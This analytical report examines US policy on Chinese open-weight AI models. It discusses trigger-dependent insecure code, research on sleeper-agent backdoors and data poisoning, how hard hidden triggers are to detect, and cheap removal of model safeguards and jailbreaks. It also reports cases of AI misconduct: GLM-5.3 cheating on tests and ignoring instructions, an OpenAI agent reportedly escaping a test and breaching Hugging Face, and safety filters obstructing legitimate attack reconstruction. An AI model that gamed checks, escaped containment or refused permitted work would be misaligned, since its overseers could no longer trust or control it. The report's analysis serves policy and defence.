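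The slant matters much more when someone relies on the model's judgment about China. Cyril Gorlla, CTGT's chief executive, gave Albergotti the example of a financial firm that asks a model about risk in the Chinese property market. A slightly optimistic answer would be harder to notice than a refusal to discuss Tiananmen and could cost the firm far more.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek's code

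In their letter to Airbnb, the chairmen cite a stranger effect, in which politically sensitive words make a model write less secure code. The evidence is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks and added a phrase about the customer, such as that it was based in Tibet. The phrase had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike tried 121 versions of the added text, including none at all, and ran each version of each task five times:

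50 × 121 × 5 = 30,250 prompts

When CrowdStrike's prompts included no extra details, 19 percent of the programs R1 wrote contained vulnerabilities. When CrowdStrike said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 percent contained severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the increase is 43 percent, or about eight percentage points.

Each version produced 250 answers, so the Tibet result means 68 flawed programs instead of about 48. If the phrase made no difference, a gap that large would still appear by chance about three times in 100, so comparing 120 versions against the baseline could produce three or four such gaps by chance alone. The overall finding is more convincing than the Tibet result because CrowdStrike also reports significantly worse code for mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs, and chance gaps would be unlikely to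 coincide with the subjects that Beijing censors.

Another AI model graded the programs and was 91 percent accurate on a sample of 85 that a person had also graded. Its mistakes would matter most if the political phrases affected the grader as well as R1.

CrowdStrike also tested Western models with these prompts. Its write-up covers two of them, both open-weight, but gives no figures for how the political phrases changed the security of their code. It says only that Western models would almost always write code for Falun Gong. Without security figures for these models, readers can't tell how much of the effect is specific to DeepSeek.

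The chairmen went well beyond the study when they told Airbnb that Qwen "introduces identical structural vulnerabilities" because Alibaba works under the same censorship rules as DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's published results cover only R1 and a smaller model distilled from it. CrowdStrike said that similar biases could affect any model, and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write bad code. It suggested that political training had taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this had affected the code it wrote.

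### Booz Allen's four Chinese models

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, published in June 2026, covers Qwen. Booz Allen, a large US government contractor, tested four Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials, according to its main report. It asked the models for the same software with and without a statement that the customer was a US government agency.

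The vulnerability score for Qwen3-Coder's programs rose by 130 percent when the customer was the government. The DeepSeek and MiniMax models' scores rose by no more than 20 percent, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18 percent. Booz Allen says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional, and it saw no model add a backdoor (a secret way in) to the code.

These numbers come from a smaller sample than the total number of runs suggests. Booz Allen reports 3,389 runs in the study's technical appendix, but it scored only 1,016 of them for vulnerabilities because the models refused many requests. That is about 200 per model, or seven or eight for each of the 27 customer descriptions if they were spread evenly. Booz Allen repeated key tests up to 15 times, which helps, but it gives no margin of error for the 130 percent figure.

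The comparison is also weak because it includes only one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. That model was one of the most expensive available, so its better result could reflect its price and quality rather than its country of origin. An American open-weight model such as Nemotron would have been a fairer test of what a company would get by switching at a similar cost.

Booz Allen had a better control for refusals. It wrote pairs of requests on behalf of American agencies, changing only whether the request concerned China or Russia. One pair, for example, was about detecting hackers from each country. Booz Allen says the Chinese models refused the China version "in all cases" and complied with the Russia version. "All cases" can't be literally true, because refusal rates in its chart of China-related government tasks peak at 80 percent. Still, the pairs are good evidence that the models were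 protecting Chinese interests rather than avoiding military or police work in general, though a programmer can see when a model refuses.

The Kimi result is probably the most useful for the companies in the inquiry. Albergotti names Kimi 2.5 as the base of Cursor's Composer 2, and it was the only Chinese model tested whose code got no worse when written for the government. The result may not hold for Composer 2, because Anysphere trained it further, but it is more relevant than CrowdStrike's test of a DeepSeek model from January 2025. Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, and it also sells testing and security services to that market.

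R1 wrote vulnerable code about one time in five even when prompts didn't mention Tibet, so a company that used its programs unchecked would have had a serious problem regardless of the political effect. Booz Allen says that standard security scanners missed many of the flaws it found, so checking the code isn't simple.

### A trigger nobody thinks to test

CrowdStrike could find its effect because Tibet and Falun Gong were obvious words to try. A saboteur would choose a less obvious trigger. They would train the model on many examples of good behavior, plus some in which the trigger appears and the model does something harmful. The model can learn both patterns and behave well until the trigger appears.

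Researchers at Anthropic reported in January 2024 that they had trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make a model's behavior change when it saw a trigger phrase, whether the model had 600 million weights or 13 billion. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, so the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a model to steal passwords.

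Ordinary testing can find rare mistakes if it covers enough exchanges, but a trigger might never occur in normal use. If the trigger were four words in a particular order, chosen from 10,000 common ones, there would be 10¹⁶ possibilities. Trying them all at a million a second would take more than 300 years. If the trigger were a date in 2028, a model could pass every realistic test before then.

Even a tester who guesses the right word may miss a subtle effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the share of flawed programs from 19 to 27.2 percent, a company would need about 415 programs generated with the word in the prompt and 415 without it. Booz Allen says most companies' purchasing tests run each prompt once.

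Open weights also let researchers look inside a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared the internal activity of different models and found a pattern in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 that corresponded to alignment with the Chinese government. It then measured the pattern's effect on answers to 30 neutrally worded questions. The comparison can find a difference without anyone guessing a trigger first. But it relies on how a model processes the text researchers give it, so it would probably miss a pattern that stays inactive until a secret phrase appears.

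In April, the chairmen asked Airbnb whether anyone had independently checked its Chinese models for backdoors or "poisoned parameters". Moolenaar had already said in the announcement by the House Select Committee on the CCP that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". Albergotti wrote three months later that no solid evidence had ever confirmed the fear of hidden backdoors. The report's classified annex may contain something new, but the public record supports Moolenaar's statement only if "hidden vulnerabilities" means flaws like those CrowdStrike and Booz Allen measured.

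The fact that no one has found a hidden trigger is only weak reassurance, because a good one would be so hard to find. The risk of exposure is a better reason to doubt that Alibaba or Moonshot has planted one. Anyone can keep a copy of published weights and examine it for years with improving tools, and a single confirmed trigger could destroy foreign customers' trust in every Chinese model. Sabotage through an API would be less risky for the developer, who could change the model for one customer and then change it back.

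A company has some of the same doubt about any model it didn't train. It can't inspect Claude's weights at all, and an outsider could plant documents on the web that an American developer might collect as training data. The *Nature* researchers found more than three million Chinese-language documents in a public training set, and signs that Claude and GPT models had learned distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media. Those phrases are propaganda rather than sabotage, but documents planted for sabotage could get into a model the same way.

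A developer's nationality can still affect how likely sabotage is. Anthropic answers to American courts and customers, while Beijing could secretly pressure Alibaba. But nationality doesn't change what a test can find, so the most dependable protection is to limit what any model can do. If Airbnb's assistant can open only the booking of the guest it is talking to, no trigger can make it reveal another guest's door code.

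## Hacking and military use of freely downloadable models

The chairmen include hacking under their fifth finding, and there is good evidence for this danger. Their other worries, such as leaked data, slanted answers and hidden triggers, are problems for companies that run Chinese models, but a hacker can use one to attack a bank that has never used AI. Even if Airbnb and DoorDash deleted every Chinese model, a criminal in another country could still download the same ones, so the danger isn't a reason for any particular American company to change its supplier.

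### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

The chairmen's main example is Anthropic's September test of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In the foreword posted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they call Anthropic only "an American frontier AI developer".

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the owner never allowed, such as opening a customer database to a stranger. Anthropic gave the model only to trusted defenders so that they could find flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws. On September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that similarly capable models "have now arrived".

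The chairmen write that GLM-5.3 builds exploits at a level "comparable to Mythos Preview". Anthropic's researchers write in their introduction that both models are strong at building exploits, which is not quite a claim that the two are equal. Abdullahi (2026) uses the weaker word "nears" in the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

CAISI, the testing center at NIST, had published its own assessment on September 17. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. That comparison covers only downloadable models, so it doesn't establish how close GLM-5.3 came to Mythos Preview.

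Zhipu, or Z.ai, had already compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model that only vetted organizations can use. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen give these results from the company:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws and confirming them) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into working attacks) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
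| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. It also gained less from extra time, completing 25 more tasks when given four more hours, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more. Z.ai chose the tests and wants its model to look good, but it probably did not invent the results, because it reported losing on three of the four measures.

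GLM-5.3 was much better at hacking than earlier open-weight models. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K3 had scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, already higher than GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found on October 30 that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The improvement was partly deliberate. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments.

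Writing an exploit is only one step in a real attack. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on whole attacks, in which a model has to complete several stages in a row. It completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). "At least once" could mean that most attempts failed. An attacker can keep trying, though. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts:

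1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

On a real network, the failed attempts might alert somebody.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the model as cheating. If a test checks only the final answer, a model that cheats may score better than it would perform in a real attack. An American company considering GLM-5.3 for ordinary work should probably worry more about this behavior than about the model's hacking skills.

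### Is the six-month lead gone?

The chairmen concluded from the Anthropic test that the United States no longer has a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The research group Epoch AI has a broader measure, an index of cyber ability. On that index, GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, so by this measure it was about level with the closed models of January or February, which came at least two months before Mythos Preview.

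Both results can be right, because GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview at building exploits and still trail it in other cyber skills. But the chairmen picked the comparison that gives the shorter gap. Earlier tests by the UK's AI Security Institute also showed the gap narrowing. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautioned that the tests did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the recent jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated much of it.

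### What the safeguards are worth

Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. It then published them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The model has 320 billion weights, so a copy stored at 4 bits per weight takes up about 160 gigabytes and fits on a few data-center chips.

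Users can cheaply remove the safeguards on a downloaded model. According to the chairmen's figures, reported in Bot Mutiny, an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut GLM-5.3's refusal rate from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

Many attackers wouldn't need to spend even that. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but it also has an advantage over Z.ai because it can still police how customers use Claude.

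Removing a model's refusals doesn't improve its hacking skills, so doing this to a model that can't hack does little harm. GLM-5.3 can hack, and with its refusals removed, it will also help attackers do so. Defenders get the same skills, as Anthropic's researchers acknowledge, and a small hospital can use GLM-5.3 to check its own systems without asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. But a model can find a flaw in minutes, while a hospital may need weeks to install the repair on every machine.

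### The South Korean breaches

The chairmen call the autumn 2026 attacks on South Korean banks "an early warning". The breaches came to light on September 30. A week later, they were reported to have affected at least seven institutions and 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026), which described them as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By October 14, the Financial Services Commission, the country's regulator, had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026). Some of the records included resident registration numbers.

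Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89. The breach exposed the affected Shinhan customers' names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits.

According to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026), investigators found traces of ARTEX in the attacks. ARTEX is a Chinese-made tool for penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses. It uses a separate language model for reasoning, and automates finding flaws and working out how to get from one to the next.

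The police had established much less about who was behind the attacks. They had found 28 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections, but the attacker had used most of them as cover. They hadn't decided whether to look for one person or an organized group (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

The public evidence about the models comes from a private company's report, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026). CrowdStrike found ARTEX settings and records of sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in folders the attacker had left open on the internet. These files showed that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, an American closed model, in some of the Claude Code sessions. The chairmen attribute their account of the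 DeepSeek model to "public reports", which is fair, since no Korean authority appears to have confirmed it.

In one session the attacker asked for help with a résumé for a 26-year-old security researcher from Guangdong, after entering a birth date that would have made the person 19. Nobody has verified either age. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), the records contained no specific plan for making money. Nothing published connects the attacker to the Chinese government or to DeepSeek.

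The case is weaker evidence about downloadable models than it first appears, because CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek's model through a reseller's API, not by downloading the weights. If the reseller passed the requests on to DeepSeek, DeepSeek could have cut the reseller off, much as OpenAI can close an account, but it could have done nothing if the reseller ran its own copy. The published evidence doesn't settle which it was. The attacker also used Grok, which shows that criminals can use a model even when its weights are private.

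President Lee Jae Myung said AI had made it possible "to hack with ease even without specialized skills." If a lone 19-year-old did the hacking, the president was clearly right. Weak defenses also helped. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 (23 percent) of the 555 financial firms they reviewed. The regulator's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, told parliament that "even in some very basic areas, our response has been inadequate." A bank with such gaps would probably gain more from fixing them than from any action Congress takes on Qwen.

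### The Chinese military's tenders

The committees also looked at Chinese military procurement, and IANS reports two cases. A July 2026 tender for a cyber training facility of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, required the winning bidder to integrate DeepSeek. A separate military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. The committees added that major American companies were using some of the same model families.

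DoorDash has paid no Chinese developer, so its use of a model does not support military work, even if the PLA uses the same model.

The tenders are good evidence that the PLA wants these models, but much weaker evidence about the companies that made them. A tender is a buyer's request to contractors, and a contractor can download DeepSeek's open weights, install the model on a closed network and collect the fee without telling DeepSeek. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers with links to the PLA had similarly adapted an American model, Meta's Llama, into a tool for military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Few people would take that as evidence that Meta worked for the PLA.

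American developers have much more direct ties to their own country's armed forces. In mid-2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A foreign company that refused any model with military customers would have to give up most of the best American ones. The chairmen's real objection is to which military benefits, a reasonable concern for American lawmakers. But to support it, they need evidence that a developer has helped the PLA, such as a contract, custom training or staff on site.

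The chairmen may have such evidence about Zhipu. One of the report's annexes is titled "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", after the military branch that China created in 2024 for operations on computer networks. Judging by the contents page, the annex is at most a page long. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, saying that the company's research advanced China's military modernization. American companies generally need a licence to export controlled technology to a company on that list, but they can still download its models. The listing makes the public case against Zhipu stronger than the one against Alibaba or Moonshot. But none of the three companies in the inquiry has said publicly that it relies on a Zhipu model.

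### The same risk from American models

American open-weight models carry the same misuse risk. Nvidia cannot control how people use downloaded copies of Nemotron, just as Zhipu cannot control how they use copies of GLM-5.3. The American models are less useful to hackers for now mainly because they are less capable, and the chairmen's proposed initiative would make them more capable.

In their July update, posted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, the chairmen called for stronger American open-weight models. On the same page, the committee described a closed-door demonstration of "jailbroken" AI and warned that extremists were turning to "uncensored" models without safety guardrails. Open-weight models are the easiest to strip of those guardrails, and the chairmen haven't explained how they would deal with that risk.

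Their best answer is probably that attackers can already download GLM-5.3, so an American model that was equally good at hacking would give them little they don't have. That answer fails if the American model is better. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned publicly on August 17 about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art. The warning suits OpenAI's business, since the company earns its money from closed models, but it applies to American open-weight models as much as to Chinese ones.

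Some customers don't need a model with dangerous skills. A model that answers Airbnb's guests doesn't need to be able to break into a server, and a small American model could do that job with little risk to anyone. Avoiding those skills is harder for Anysphere and DoorDash, which want models that are very good at code, because finding a flaw in order to fix it is also the first step in an attack. In Z.ai's results, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but trailed far behind at exploiting them. The two skills are evidently separable to some extent, so an American developer might be able to build a model that is much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them.

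Developers can also test what a model could do with its safeguards removed before they publish it. In 2025, OpenAI trained a version of its OSS models to be as harmful as possible in biology and hacking. It released the OSS models after concluding that even this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. The government could ask developers for a similar test in exchange for federal computing. But some models would fail, quite possibly including the ones good enough to replace Kimi. The chairmen would then have to choose between their two aims.

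China may face the same choice. In Shen's article, Mark Witzke suggests that Beijing might stop its developers from publishing their best models. If it did, criminals and foreign armies looking for the best model to download might have to use an American one, perhaps one funded by the chairmen's initiative.

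## Disclosure, bans and penalties that are proposed, and who objects

Apart from the American initiative, the chairmen mostly want to find out where Chinese models are running and keep them out of the most sensitive places. These proposals are milder than the press release's language about addiction suggests. Neither Smalley nor Bot Mutiny lists a general ban among the recommendations. If Congress enacted every measure they describe, DoorDash could still use Kimi to review its code, and Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer guests.

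Some of the measures already exist in part.

| Recommendation | Who could put it into effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance standard and AI bill of materials | A standards agency such as NIST, with Congress or federal buyers making it compulsory | Proposed |
| Ban in federal systems and contract work | Congress, or the White House through purchasing rules | Partly in force, mainly at the Defense Department |
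| Ban in high-risk infrastructure functions | Congress and each industry's regulator | Proposed |
| Systematic evaluation | CAISI, with money from Congress | CAISI tests some models |
| Threat sharing | AI developers and security agencies | Three agencies issued a joint advisory in September |
| Penalties for illicit distillation | The Commerce and Treasury departments | A House bill, but no known penalties |
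| Work with allies | The State Department | Diplomats are already raising distillation abroad |

### Listing what is inside a product

A provenance standard would specify what developers must record about a model's origins. An AI bill of materials would give buyers that record, much as a software bill of materials lists a program's components. The US government began pressing its suppliers for software bills of materials after a 2021 executive order.

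An entry for Composer 2 might name Moonshot as the base model's developer and give the version of Kimi, its licence, the training Anysphere added and the company whose servers run Composer 2. Further training changes a file's hash, so Anysphere could record the hashes of both the file it downloaded and the file it produced. If every later company did the same, a buyer could follow the records back to Moonshot.

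One careless company is enough to break that chain. Suppose a model passes through four companies, each with a 90 percent chance of keeping a proper record:

0.9⁴ = 66%

About a third of such products would then reach the buyer with an incomplete history, even though nobody had lied. A company could also hide its base model by leaving it out, and an outsider would again discover the omission only by luck.

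Airbnb and DoorDash would have little extra work, since they have already told the committees which models they use. A small software company that built its product on someone else's fine-tuned model might have to ask its supplier for information the supplier never kept. The standard would have little effect until somebody required it. Federal purchasing is the obvious place to start, because a company that had to prepare the list for an agency could also give it to other customers.

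### Does Composer 2 count as Chinese?

Any label or ban needs a definition of a Chinese model. Nathan Lambert has noted that it isn't obvious what a company should disclose about an American model that was derived from a Chinese one or trained partly on a Chinese model's answers. Three possible definitions give quite different results.

| Model | Chinese if its latest developer is Chinese | Chinese if its weights began as a Chinese model's | Chinese if any Chinese model contributed |
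|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, as Alibaba published it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Airbnb's fine-tuned Qwen | No | Yes | Yes |
| Composer 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inkling | No | No | Yes |

If a model's nationality depended on its latest developer, the rule would be almost worthless. Airbnb could make Qwen legally American with one round of fine-tuning, which cost $50 in chip time in the earlier example.

Counting every contribution, by contrast, would cover too many models. It would include Inkling, one of the American open-weight models that the chairmen might hope will replace Kimi. The same reasoning would make Kimi partly American if Kimi learned from Claude. The count could eventually include almost every model, because American developers train on web pages, which contain text generated by Chinese models.

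The origin of the weights is the best of the three tests. It covers both Composer 2 and Airbnb's Qwen, and an inspector with access to the files can often check it by comparing them. It also fits the limited evidence on political slant, which persisted in models retrained from Chinese weights but not in the one CTGT trained only on DeepSeek's answers.

This test still treats light and heavy retraining alike. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" its version of Qwen, and might reasonably object to having the same label as a company that changed nothing. A percentage rule could separate them. If a Chinese developer spent 3 million hours of chip time on a base model and an American company added 9 million, the Chinese share would be 25 percent:

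3 ÷ (3 + 9) = 25%

But the American company could lower that share by training for longer, without removing whatever worried the government in the base model. Many developers also don't publish their training time.

A disclosure rule can avoid some of this difficulty by requiring companies to report how they built a model rather than classify it. Anysphere could state that it built Composer 2 from Kimi and trained it further, and customers could decide whether to call it Chinese. Under a ban, an official would still have to decide whether a contractor may use the model.

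It is also unclear whether the rules would cover code written with the models. A program written with Composer 2 contains none of Kimi's weights, so its bill of materials wouldn't normally list Kimi. Yet the studies by CrowdStrike and Booz Allen were about flaws in this kind of code. The simplest solution is to require better checks on all code for sensitive systems, whichever model wrote it.

### The administration's disclosure plan

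Two days before the chairmen released their report, Reuters wrote that the Trump administration was considering its own disclosure rule. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post carried the story on November 18 under the title *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

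The aim was to discourage companies from relying on the models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters called the approach "name and shame". It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Moolenaar welcomed it, telling Reuters that disclosure was "an important step in managing the potential risks", according to the version of the story carried by AsiaOne.

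Disclosure may not do much to shame companies whose executives already speak openly about using Chinese models. Brian Chesky publicly praised Qwen in October 2025, and Airbnb was still using it 13 months later. Other executives have boasted about their savings. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, which reproduces part of a July CNBC story, names Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and Flo Crivello of the AI startup Lindy. Disclosure would have more effect on companies whose customers don't know which models they use, or whose customers are banks and hospitals with their own security departments.

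The content of the notice matters too. A notice that read only "we use Qwen" would worry guests who assumed that Alibaba could read their messages, without explaining where the messages go. Airbnb says in its defense that it runs its Chinese models through approved American providers and keeps data separate, which is an argument for a more detailed notice. Moolenaar responds that risks remain even when a company runs a model on its own infrastructure. He is right about slanted answers and insecure code, but a guest asking about a door code has much less reason to care about those.

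A disclosure rule would also need a threshold for which models count. DoorDash reported 25 model families by counting only those that had cost at least $5,000. If companies had to list every model an engineer had ever tried, nearly every large company's website might carry the warning, and people would learn to ignore it. California has had this problem since the 1980s with its warnings about chemicals that cause cancer, which appear in so many places that few people read them. A public list could also help attackers, who would know which model to practice on before trying to hijack a company's agent. Companies could avoid that by giving the details privately to business customers and regulators.

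Neither the Treasury nor the White House science office has an obvious general power to dictate what companies put on their websites. The Securities and Exchange Commission could require something similar of publicly traded companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, but its rules would not cover many startups.

The First Amendment also limits what the government can make a company say. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule requiring meat labels to name the countries where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A year later the same court struck down a rule that made companies declare that certain products hadn't been found "conflict free", a reference to minerals from the war in Congo. A plain statement that a support assistant runs on Qwen looks more like the meat label. A company would have a much better chance in court challenging a required notice that implied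 disloyalty.

### What federal agencies and their contractors may use

The federal government can refuse to buy Chinese AI without restricting anyone else's use of it, and it has already begun to do so. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* describes section 1532 of last year's defense act as the first statutory ban on particular foreign AI products. The ban covers certain Chinese and Russian systems and names DeepSeek. The Defense Department has alternatives. Lawfare reports that it launched its own platform in December 2025 with models from companies such as Google and xAI.

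Some government departments have banned Chinese models, according to CNBC, but a government website was still running one from Alibaba this September. The chairmen want to bar the models from all federal systems. Moolenaar had already sponsored a similar bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, which was introduced in June 2025 with Democratic support. It would have a federal council publish a list of AI systems from adversary countries, which agencies could use only for exceptional purposes such as research, counterterrorism and mission-critical work. The bill doesn't appear to have become law.

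Extending the ban to contractors would affect far more people, because the government spends roughly $750 billion a year on contracts. The effect would depend on whether a contractor must keep Chinese models out of its federal work or out of its whole business. Congress chose the stricter version for Huawei. Since 2020, agencies have generally been unable to contract with companies that rely on Huawei equipment, even if they don't use it for government work.

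The chairmen appear to want the narrower version of the ban, since both Smalley and Bot Mutiny describe it as covering work on government contracts. A consulting firm could then let its programmers use Composer 2 on a project for a retailer but not on one for the Navy. Many firms would probably drop the tool altogether, because that is easier than making sure 5,000 programmers use it only on permitted projects. Anysphere could therefore lose customers that would still be legally allowed to use Composer 2 for other work.

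Bot Mutiny reports that the chairmen would allow a "narrow" waiver. They need at least one, because CAISI has to run Chinese models to test them. Similarly, an agency's security team has to run GLM-5.3 against the agency's network to find out whether the model can break in.

*Why Chinese open-source AI models are indispensable to U.S. tech players* (2026), an article in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, says that an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face reportedly asked several closed American models to help reconstruct the attack, but their safety filters hindered the work, and a Chinese open-weight model completed the reconstruction within hours. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the story, but any agency that has to investigate an attack quickly could face the same problem. A waiver that took three weeks would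 come too late, so a narrow waiver should at least allow emergency use with a report afterwards.

### Power grids, hotels and restaurants

The proposed infrastructure ban covers only "high-risk" functions. The US government counts 16 sectors as critical infrastructure, including one that covers hotels and other lodging and another that covers restaurants. Without that limit, the ban could reach Airbnb and DoorDash, even for tasks that don't affect anyone's safety, such as summarizing a refund dispute.

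Under a ban by function, a power company could use Qwen to answer questions about bills but not to adjust the flow of electricity. Other uses are harder to classify. If a programmer used Composer 2 to write code for the control system, that code would run on the grid, with any mistakes the model had made, even though the model itself would not. Regulators would have to decide whether writing the code is itself a high-risk function.

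Different officials would also have to enforce the ban in each sector. The Transportation Security Administration can order pipeline companies to improve their security, as it did in 2021 after a ransomware attack shut down a major fuel pipeline. The federal government has weaker powers over water systems. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew cybersecurity requirements for them after several states and water associations sued. CISA, the agency most concerned with infrastructure security, mostly gives advice. Congress would probably have to pass a law before the ban could apply everywhere.

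Mark Montgomery argues that companies and utilities will always put savings before security. His argument is strongest for water companies, because a company that chooses a cheap model keeps all the savings, while thousands of households share the harm if the model fails. Disclosure wouldn't help those households much, since most people can't change their water supplier. But his argument supports rules for every risky model, including poorly tested American ones.

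### Evaluation and warnings

Systematic evaluation would require the least of companies. CAISI would test important Chinese models and publish the results, which DoorDash could use or ignore. CAISI would have to work quickly, because Z.ai released GLM-5.4 67 days after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17.

The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), a bill with a different aim, would be much too slow for this purpose. It would require a report on China's advanced AI capabilities within 180 days and then every year for three years. If a developer released a new model every six months, parts of each report would be out of date long before the next one. The September open-source bill also includes work of this kind and, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would publicize the risks of using Chinese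 models.

Even if CAISI tested models promptly, it would cover only the versions their developers published. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, so Airbnb would still have to test its own version. CAISI could help by publishing its test questions and software as well as its scores, though developers might then train their models to pass. Victoria Espinel, chief executive of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, similarly argues that governments should invest in shared evaluation frameworks, tools for simulating attacks and reference data (Espinel, 2026). The chairmen and their industry critics could probably agree on this recommendation sooner than on any other.

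The recommendations on sharing threat information would mainly affect AI developers. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Associated Press that distillation is hard to pick out among millions of ordinary requests. In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, O'Brien reports Chan's view that American developers could do better by sharing information, with the federal government's help. For example, if Anthropic closed a network of false accounts, it could pass the payment details and network addresses to OpenAI before the same people signed up there.

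Developers have also acted on their own. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new defenses in October. One stops users from editing earlier messages in a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract. Measures like this could affect ordinary customers, since some programs edit past messages for innocent reasons. Stricter identity checks would inconvenience everyone.

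The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they exchange information about cyber threats, but actions that only break consumer terms of service don't count as threats. Fraudulent accounts and disguised connections involve more than breaking terms of service, so developers would have a good argument that the act covers such conduct, but they might want Congress to say so. Legis1 notes that Congress had extended the act only until September 30, 2026, so any lasting program would need another extension or protections of its own.

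### Penalties for the developers

The chairmen discuss punishing illicit distillation under the heading "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". In April, the Select Committee wanted the Commerce Department to "treat model extraction as industrial espionage", according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore.

A bill by Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, would take up that demand. PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models* identifies it as the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, or H.R. 8283. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft under which the government would identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copied American models. The government would then consider putting them on the Entity List or imposing sanctions under a 1977 emergency-powers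 law, but the president would not have to do either.

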